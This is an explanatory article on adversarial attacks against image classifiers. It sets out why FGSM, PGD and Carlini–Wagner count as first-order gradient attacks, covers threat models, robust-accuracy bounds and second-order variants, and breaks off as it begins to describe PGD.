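# Why the FGSM, PGD and C&amp;W attacks are grouped as first-order attacks in robustness evaluation

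## White-box attacks, input gradients and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input changed, within an allowed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. Most of the research concerns images, where the change can be too small for a person to see. Papers that propose defences repeatedly use three methods of making such inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard test after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to attack networks and to train them.

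Recent publications still group FGSM, PGD and C&W together. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (November 2026) tested a new defence with exactly these three attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) presents them together as gradient-based attacks, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies all three as optimisation-based methods in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

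FGSM, PGD and C&W are grouped as first-order attacks because all three use the gradient of a loss with respect to the input to choose how to change that input. Resistance to one is therefore some evidence of resistance to the others, but a defence that spoils the gradient can make all three fail on a model that is still easy to fool.

### Logits, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is the list of its pixel values, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities:

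$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Training lowers the loss, and an attacker tries to raise it. The margin, $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$, is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it tracks the predicted label more closely than the loss does. It is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong.

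Cross-entropy and the margin can differ on which input is closer to failure. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 0.1 and every other class 0, it barely classifies the input correctly, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. A three-class network with logits 1.5, 1.8 and 0.2, where the first class is correct, misclassifies its input with a cross-entropy of only 0.96. Croce and Hein (2020) likewise note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the negative of the margin, which they call the CW loss, has a direct interpretation in terms of the classifier's decision, unlike cross-entropy.

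An attacker needs a loss because the predicted label stays constant as the input changes and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A loss changes gradually, and its gradient gives a direction in which to move the input.

### What the attacker wants and may change

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

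An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner worked only with targeted attacks. These can also solve the untargeted problem, because the attacker can target each wrong class in turn and keep the result closest to the original input.

The capability is usually a perturbation limit, $\epsilon$, on the size of the change $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the input. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

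$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The most common limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Digital images typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every red, green and blue value move by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

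An $\ell_2$ limit permits different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Moving all of them by 8 levels gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the common $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. Under that limit, an attacker could move a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2 levels each. A robustness figure applies only to the norm and $\epsilon$ used to measure it, so it means little if they aren't reported.

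*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) distinguishes two problems that an attacker can set up with these norms. The first is to raise the loss as far as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change, which FGSM and PGD attempt. The second is to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label, which C&W attempts. Neither problem has a practical exact solution for ordinary networks, so all three attacks are approximations.

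Norm limits are a proxy for whether a person would still give the altered image its original label, which is harder to define mathematically. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses limits small enough that the true label should not change. Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails even under a small norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

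### The input gradient

The attacker's knowledge matters mainly because it determines whether the attacker can compute the input gradient, which is the vector of derivatives of a loss with respect to the input values, with the weights held fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient contains 3,072 numbers. Each is the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases.

In training, backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find the derivative with respect to every weight. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, with the input held fixed. An attacker continues the same backward pass to the input layer and changes the input to raise the loss, without changing the weights. One forward pass and one backward pass give all 3,072 input derivatives.

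Suppose that a classifier has two inputs, class $a$ is correct, and the logits are $z_a = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $z_b = x_1 + 2x_2$. At the input $(0.6, 0.5)$ the logits are 2.3 and 1.6, so the margin is 0.7. The margin equals $2x_1 - x_2$, so its input gradient is $(2, -1)$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 increases the margin by 0.02, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.01. An attacker who wants to reduce the margin should therefore lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$. The input gradient of the cross-entropy at the same point is about $(-0.66, 0.33)$, so the same changes increase the loss.

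With more classes the two gradients can part company. The formula that Croce and Hein give for the gradient of the cross-entropy amounts to a weighted sum over the wrong classes $k$:

$$\sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

A small step along this vector combines a push to lower the correct logit with a push to raise every rival logit, weighted by that rival's current probability, whereas the margin involves only the strongest rival. As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient in the formula approaches zero. This is one cause of gradient masking, in which following the gradients fails to find adversarial examples that exist.

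A white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, can run this backward pass directly. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attackers, who have less information, into those who can query the model for its output probabilities, those who receive only the predicted label, and those who build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the real one. An attacker with access to probabilities can still estimate the gradient by nudging each colour value up and down and comparing the two outputs, but this takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a single gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. NIST reports that more efficient recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries for a successful attack.

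White-box access includes knowledge of the defence as well as the weights. Carlini and colleagues take this from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even when the adversary knows everything about it except a replaceable secret such as a key. They add that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and use a black-box method, so a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one. Withstanding a single white-box attack, such as FGSM, does not guarantee black-box robustness.

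### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. If $C(x)$ is the predicted label and the attack $A$ turns each test input $x_i$ into $A(x_i)$ within the limit, then

$$\mathrm{RA}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. What people would like to know is the model's true robustness: the share of inputs that keep the correct label under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Random sampling is no substitute. As Carlini and colleagues calculate, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an adversary goes looking for the failure.

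Since the point $A(x_i)$ is one of the allowed changes, an input that keeps its label under all of them must keep it at $A(x_i)$. $\mathrm{RA}_A$ can therefore never be lower than the true robustness, but it can easily be higher, because the attack can miss adversarial examples. Finding an adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier once. A failed search alone doesn't show whether no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it.

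Khan and colleagues report that their best model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, keeps roughly 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.20. This figure is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy at that limit. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on one CIFAR-10 network and shows that the gap between such a bound and the true robust accuracy depends on the attack. AutoAttack, in the last row, is Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks.

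| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.04% |
| FGSM | 56.96% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% |
| C&W | 48.19% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% |

Every row is for the same network. FGSM missed adversarial examples for at least 12.7% of the test images, since AutoAttack found that many more. The true robust accuracy is at most 44.28%, and the table doesn't show how much lower it is. *CARD* (2026) reports the same pattern for another network at 8/255: 57.52% under FGSM, 51.53% under 20-step PGD, 50.57% under a 20-step attack on the CW loss and 48.04% under AutoAttack.

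These comparisons only measure attacks against each other. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with a verifier, a program that can, given enough time, decide whether an input has an adversarial example within the limit. The verifier found one for every input on which PGD had succeeded and, on every network, for some inputs on which PGD had failed. Those networks were small by current standards because exact verification scales badly, and there is no obvious reason to expect PGD to miss fewer adversarial examples on larger ones.

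Certified methods give a lower bound on true robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs for which a verifier proves robustness within the perturbation limit. This share can never exceed the accuracy under an attack. An input without a proof may still be robust, because the verification method may be too loose to certify it (*SoK*, 2020).

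### Adversarial training

Many of the models in these tests come from adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version with FGSM and cut one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner step, and most later work has followed them. As in testing, the attack may miss the worst change,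 in which case the model is trained against a weaker one. NIST nonetheless counts adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have held up, along with randomised smoothing and formal verification. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 average 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best model without adversarial training classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly.

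## What makes an attack first-order

Mądry and colleagues describe first-order attacks as those "that rely only on first-order information", meaning input gradients. The term comes from optimisation theory, which classifies methods by the information they obtain about a function at each point they try. For an attack, the function is the loss or another quantity that the attacker computes from the logits.

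Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, uses the standard model, in which an algorithm can get information about a function only by submitting a point $x$ to an "oracle". The oracle's answer sets the order:

| Order | Answer to a query at $x$ | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | $L(x)$ | Random search |
| First | $L(x)$ and $\nabla L(x)$ | Gradient descent |
| Second | $L(x)$, $\nabla L(x)$ and $\nabla^2 L(x)$ | Newton's method |

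A product of the second-derivative matrix $\nabla^2 L(x)$ with a chosen vector also counts as a second-order answer. If $O(x)$ stands for the answer at $x$, an attack is a rule for choosing the next query from the answers so far:

$$x_{t+1} = A_t\big(O(x_1), \dots, O(x_t)\big)$$

The rule $A_t$ may be random and arbitrarily complex. Chewi notes that the model allows unlimited computation between queries, so processing gradients in a complex way doesn't raise an attack's order. This settles most of the borderline cases below.

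### The Taylor expansion and the best linear step

A Taylor expansion shows what each order contributes. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $g$ is the input gradient at $x$ and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. A zeroth-order query at $x$ supplies only the first term, a first-order query supplies the first two, and a second-order query supplies all three. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) draws the same line for neural networks: a backward pass returns the gradient, but it doesn't return the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the point moves. Halving $\delta$ halves the linear term and quarters the quadratic one, so the gradient is a better guide to small changes than to large ones.

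An attacker who has only $g$ can do no better than maximise $g\cdot\delta$ within the limit. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, each coordinate contributes $g_i\delta_i$ separately, and $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The largest possible contribution is $\epsilon|g_i|$, which the attacker gets by moving the full distance in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. Over all coordinates this gives

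$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\|g\|_1$$

Under an $\ell_2$ limit the coordinates share one budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g\cdot\delta \le \|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\|g\|_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points along the gradient and uses the whole limit:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\|g\|_2$$

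If the gradient is $g = (0.6, -0.3, 0.2)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the $\ell_\infty$ step is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$. Since $\|g\|_1 = 1.1$, this step raises the linear estimate of the loss by 0.11. The $\ell_2$ norm of $g$ is 0.7, so the $\ell_2$ step is about $(0.086, -0.043, 0.029)$ and raises the estimate by 0.07. The $\ell_\infty$ step moves the first and third coordinates equally far, although the loss is three times as sensitive to the first. The $\ell_2$ step moves furthest along the coordinates to which the loss is most sensitive.

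The $\ell_\infty$ gain grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a linear model's output can shift by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, $\epsilon n$ is about 96, so if the loss derivatives have an average size of 0.01, the loss rises by nearly 1 under a linear approximation. They obtained FGSM from this argument by treating the loss as linear around the input. For logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss depends on the input through a single linear function, the sign step is exactly the worst allowed change. On a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, this step raised the error from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

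Curvature can make the sign step suboptimal. Suppose every entry of $H$ in the three-coordinate example is 2, so the quadratic term equals $(\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3)^2$. The sign step then gains 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12. The step $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ gains only 0.05 from the linear term but 0.09 from the quadratic term, for a total of 0.14. An attacker with the Hessian could find this better step from a single query at $x$.

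A first-order attacker can also find the better step, but only by querying gradients at other points. After a change $\delta$, the gradient in this example is $g + H\delta$, and its second entry turns positive once the entries of $\delta$ add up to more than 0.15. An attack that starts at $x$ and follows the signs of the gradient reaches $\delta = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ and stays there. If it starts from a random point where the entries of $\delta$ add up to more than 0.15, it ends at $\delta = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$.

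### Access, number of steps and strength

FGSM, PGD and C&W are all first-order attacks because they work from function values and gradients. Writers often mix order with other properties when they describe attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, describes PGD as an "iterative first-order adversarial attack", FGSM as a "single-step attack" and C&W as "optimization-based", which could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that only PGD is first-order.

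An attack's order describes the queries it makes, which may be only some of those its access to the model allows. A white-box attacker may use second derivatives, or no derivatives at all. The same list places AutoAttack among the white-box attacks, even though one of its four components, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and is therefore zeroth-order.

The number of steps doesn't determine an attack's order. FGSM computes one gradient and PGD may compute 100, but both use only first derivatives. Even a single Newton step is a second-order attack, because it also uses second derivatives.

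An attack's order is also a poor guide to its strength. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared PGD with three versions of the Frank–Wolfe method. Plain Frank–Wolfe finds the point of the allowed set that is best for the linear term and moves part of the way towards it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, that point is the corner that the sign step reaches from the original input. Plain Frank–Wolfe needs the same gradients as PGD, yet it reduced accuracy more than PGD and the two more elaborate Frank–Wolfe variants did on all three model types and both datasets.

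Gradients don't guarantee success either. Chewi gives a theorem about functions on a $d$-dimensional cube whose rate of change is at most $L$. A deterministic zeroth-order method needs at least $\lfloor L/2\varepsilon\rfloor^d$ queries to come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum of every such function, and variants of the result hold for first-order methods. With 3,072 inputs, the bound is $2^{3072}$ queries even when $\lfloor L/2\varepsilon\rfloor$ is only 2, which is far too many to run. First-order attacks succeed in practice because the losses of real networks are much easier to optimize than the worst functions in that class.

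### Borderline attacks

**Momentum and Adam.** Some attacks keep a history of gradients. Ratzlaff and Li (2018), in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, give the update for one that uses momentum:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\|\nabla L(x_t)\|_1}$$

The attack moves along $v$, a weighted sum of past gradients, and computes one new gradient per step, so it is first-order. Adam, the optimiser that the C&W attack normally uses, is also first-order. It keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls first- and second-order moments, but squaring the gradient uses only first derivatives. *Functional multi-armed bandit and the best function identification problems* (2025) likewise lists momentum and Adam as first-order and Newton's method as second-order.

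An early attack on neural networks used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from how the gradient changes between steps. If a move $s$ changes the gradient by $y$, then $y \approx Hs$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and several such pairs give a rough model of $H$. *Towards Practical Second-Order Optimizers in Deep Learning* (2025) therefore groups such "quasi-Newton" methods with second-order ones. However, they are first-order in the information they query, since every $y$ is a difference between two gradients. This classification is more useful for robustness tests because a defence that spoils the gradients also spoils their differences.

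**DeepFool.** This attack looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that alters the label. Ratzlaff and Li call it an "iterative, first order method" that linearises the classifier itself. It queries the logits and their gradients, and at each step it solves the linear problem exactly. In the earlier two-input example, the margin was 0.7 and its gradient was $(2, -1)$. The shortest change that brings a linear margin to zero is

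$$\delta = -0.7\,\frac{(2,-1)}{2^2+1^2} = (-0.28,\ 0.14)$$

DeepFool uses no training loss, but the margin is as good a function to query as cross-entropy, so the attack is first-order.

**SPSA.** Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation estimates a gradient from outputs. It draws a vector $v$ of random signs, evaluates the loss at two points and forms

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+cv) - L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v$$

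for a small number $c$. It then climbs along $\hat g$ as a gradient attack would. SPSA is zeroth-order, because both answers are function values. It might seem natural to classify it by what it estimates, but *First- and Second-Order High Probability Complexity Bounds for Trust-Region Methods* (2022) describes how to approximate Hessians as well as gradients from function values alone. On that classification, an attacker who sees only outputs could run a "second-order" attack.

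Mądry and colleagues call transfer attacks, which are built on a substitute model, "zero order" because the attacker receives no gradient from the target. These attacks are usually first-order with respect to the substitute, however, so problems with the substitute's gradient affect the results on the target. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) generated transfer examples on a network whose loss was often too close to zero to give a usable gradient. Correcting for this and for non-differentiable operations in the substitute changed the target models' average accuracy by 11.16 percentage points.

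### Why attacks rarely use second derivatives

One reason is the memory and computation that the Hessian requires. The input Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. For a 224 × 224 colour image it has nearly 23 billion, which take up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. An attacker can avoid storing the matrix by computing only products $Hv$, but each product gives the curvature along just one direction. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a low-compute method for adversarial training, describes the computation needed for the Hessian as prohibitive for large problems. The method instead infers curvature from the angle between the input gradients before and after an attack step, both of which are available from ordinary training with almost no extra computation.

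The other reason is that the Hessian of a typical network contains little extra information. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network is piecewise linear: the input space divides into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Any curvature of the loss inside a region must therefore come from softmax and cross-entropy. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, derive the result, which amounts to

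$$H = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J$$

where $J$ contains the gradients of the logits and $p$ the class probabilities. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank is at most the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, the loss therefore curves in at most ten of 3,072 independent directions. The result covers networks built from ReLU, convolutional and fully connected layers, with or without batch normalisation. Networks with smooth activations have a further term from their own curvature, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues is negligible.

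The formula shows that $H$ is of limited use to an attacker. With two classes, the loss curves only along the gradient, so the Hessian gives no better direction within the region. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the matrix in brackets shrinks towards zero along with the gradient, so second derivatives don't help an attack on a saturated loss. The margin is a difference between linear functions, so it has no curvature within a region except where two rival classes tie.

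The network's own nonlinearity is at the boundaries between regions, and the derivatives at a single point don't show where those boundaries are. An attack within the usual limits crosses many of them. Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step of 8/255 on one CIFAR-10 network switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off and changed which input was largest in 20.60% of the max-pooling windows. Such changes can show up in gradients taken at several points, but not in a Hessian taken at the starting point.

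### What second-order attacks have gained

Yao and colleagues tested attacks that use the Hessian $H$, replacing the gradient $g$ in the two one-step formulas with $H^{-1}g$, the direction that Newton's method uses. They limited perturbations to 0.1 ($\ell_\infty$) and 2.8 ($\ell_2$) for MNIST, and to 0.02 and 1.2 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of the normally trained networks.

| Change to the input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
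|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(H^{-1}g)$ | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| $\epsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| $\epsilon\,H^{-1}g/\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert_2$ | 33.21% | 22.93% |

The Newton step was weaker than the gradient step in every comparison, including those on ten adversarially trained networks. Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons: the Hessian's low rank causes numerical problems when solving for $H^{-1}g$, and the best attack moves toward the decision boundary, which isn't always the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

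The Newton step $H^{-1}g$ is also a poor choice for an attacker because it divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. This shrinks the components along which the loss bends upwards most, where an attacker has the most to gain. The step that maximises the quadratic approximation under an $\ell_2$ limit normally has the form $(\lambda I - H)^{-1}g$, with $\lambda$ larger than every eigenvalue of $H$, and it enlarges those components. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against Newton steps than against using curvature.

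Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, report better results with an iterated attack that also aims for $H^{-1}g$. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, accuracy was 42.86% under 20-step PGD, 40.59% under AutoAttack and 38.19% under their method. The comparison with PGD is uneven because a single step of their attack on CIFAR-10, at the precision they recommend, needs 65 to 117 Hessian products. Each product takes another gradient, so one step uses more computation than the whole PGD run. Extra computation is less likely to explain the lead over AutoAttack, which is itself computationally heavy. On a network trained with a curvature-based defence, however, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 19.66% compared with 35.45% for their method.

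Despite its name, this attack is first-order by the definition above. Qian and colleagues approximate each Hessian product by a difference between gradients,

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+\eta v) - \nabla L(x)}{\eta}$$

with a small $\eta$, and never query a second derivative. The same is true of the "second order attack" that Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, derive from the Hessian's main eigenvector. In practice, it averages gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the input and then takes PGD steps along the average. Against an MNIST network trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, ordinary PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 4.0 left 92.8% accuracy, and the new attack left 0.0%. When the attack used the norm from training, the difference was about one point (92.5% against 91.3%), and Li and colleagues saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10.

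*SmoothHess* (2023) directly compares using the Hessian at one point with using gradients at many. Adding the Hessian to the plain gradient usually made attacks more effective. However, averaging gradients at noisy points, with no Hessian, was more effective than that combination in every setting except the smallest perturbation on MNIST. This fits the piecewise-linear picture, in which gradients from nearby points carry information that the Hessian at $x$ lacks.

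Curvature estimates can also save time. Lee and Chandrakasan used two extra gradients to choose a promising starting point for PGD on a CIFAR-10 network that needed unusually many steps to attack. With five backward passes in total, the network's accuracy was 7.11% under ordinary PGD, 4.82% when PGD started along an estimate of the Hessian's main eigenvector, and 3.60% when it started from a quasi-Newton step. Ordinary PGD brought accuracy below 0.1% with 100 steps, so the curvature estimate substituted for more gradient steps on this network.

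Second-order information has a clearer advantage in proofs of robustness. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives bounds on a network's curvature and uses them to find, under some conditions, the exact worst-case change to the input within an $\ell_2$ limit. Gradients at individual points cannot provide such a guarantee because they don't limit how the loss behaves between those points.

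## FGSM and PGD: raising the loss within a fixed limit

FGSM and PGD both try to raise the loss as far as possible while keeping the change within a fixed limit. FGSM does this in one move. It computes the input gradient once, takes the sign step derived in the previous section at full size, and clips the result to the valid range of pixel values:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))\big)$$

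Clipping affects very dark and very bright pixels. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, a pixel at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01. The clipped step is still the best for a linear loss, because each pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that class.

### The linearity hypothesis

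Goodfellow and colleagues based FGSM on the hypothesis that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Researchers had previously attributed these examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Designers favour components such as ReLU and maxout units (a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions) because networks that behave almost linearly are easier to train. If the loss is nearly linear over the whole allowed region, a step that is optimal for a linear model should also fool a network.

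They tested this on three models without adversarial training:

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The limit for MNIST is large, but nearly all pixels in that dataset are black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 limit applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

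Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that takes so little computation as evidence for the hypothesis. They also varied $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction for one digit and found that the logits followed visibly piecewise linear paths and that the wrong label persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This result supports the hypothesis only in part, because a piecewise linear function can change slope between the original input and the edge of the allowed region.

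FGSM was designed to generate adversarial examples quickly enough for use throughout training, which the earlier L-BFGS attack was too slow to do. Carlini and Wagner stress that it is designed for speed rather than for finding the best possible change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off across 102 attack implementations. On CIFAR-10, FGSM ran in 7.9 seconds and PGD in 281.8, but FGSM was among the five weakest $\ell_\infty$ attacks and PGD among the five strongest.

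### An example in which FGSM fails

Suppose that a two-class model has two inputs, both starting at 0, and that an attacker may change each by up to 1. The margin is

$$m = 0.5 - x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 3\max(0,\ x_1 - 0.6)$$

Like a ReLU unit, the last term stays at zero until $x_1$ passes 0.6 and then rises steeply. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so it rises exactly when $m$ falls.

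At $(0,0)$ the margin is 0.5 and its gradient is $(-1, -0.1)$, so FGSM raises both inputs by the full limit of 1. The linear approximation gives a margin of $0.5 - 1 - 0.1 = -0.6$ at $(1,1)$, which would be a misclassification. But the last term adds 1.2 there, so the true margin is $+0.6$. The attack fails and leaves the model slightly more confident in the correct class than it was at $(0,0)$.

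Adversarial examples do exist here, in a strip around $x_1 = 0.6$ that covers 7.5% of the allowed square. The FGSM direction passes through the strip, and the attack would succeed with any limit between about 0.46 and 0.68, but at a limit of 1 it steps over the strip. A model's accuracy under FGSM can therefore increase with the limit, although its true robust accuracy can't, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does.

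The same effect appears in single-step attacks on real networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a normally trained network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the network's accuracy when each attack targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The limits are in colour levels out of 255, and accuracy on unaltered images was about 78%.

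| Attack | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated small steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When the limit doubled from 8 to 16, accuracy under the single-step attack rose by 2.3 points, but repeated steps found adversarial examples within the larger limit for almost every image. The choice of loss also contributed to this gap, since an untargeted version of the repeated attack left 25.9% accuracy at $\epsilon = 16$.

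### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the repeated attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), calling its untargeted form the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, takes small sign steps, and after each one clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Each step changed a pixel by one level out of 255, and the number of steps was the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 20 steps at $\epsilon = 16$. They chose this number heuristically, so that the attack could reach the edge of the allowed region while keeping the computation manageable.

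Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this method is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for constrained optimisation, applied to the negative of the loss, so each descent step aims to raise the loss itself. They ran the attack from many random starting points around the input to explore more of the allowed region.

R+FGSM, an earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues, also used a random start. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as taking a small random step, then using the rest of the limit for one gradient step. In software, the basic iterative method and PGD can differ by a single option. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) list the same main settings for both attacks, plus a switch in PGD for the random start.

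For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, PGD works as follows:

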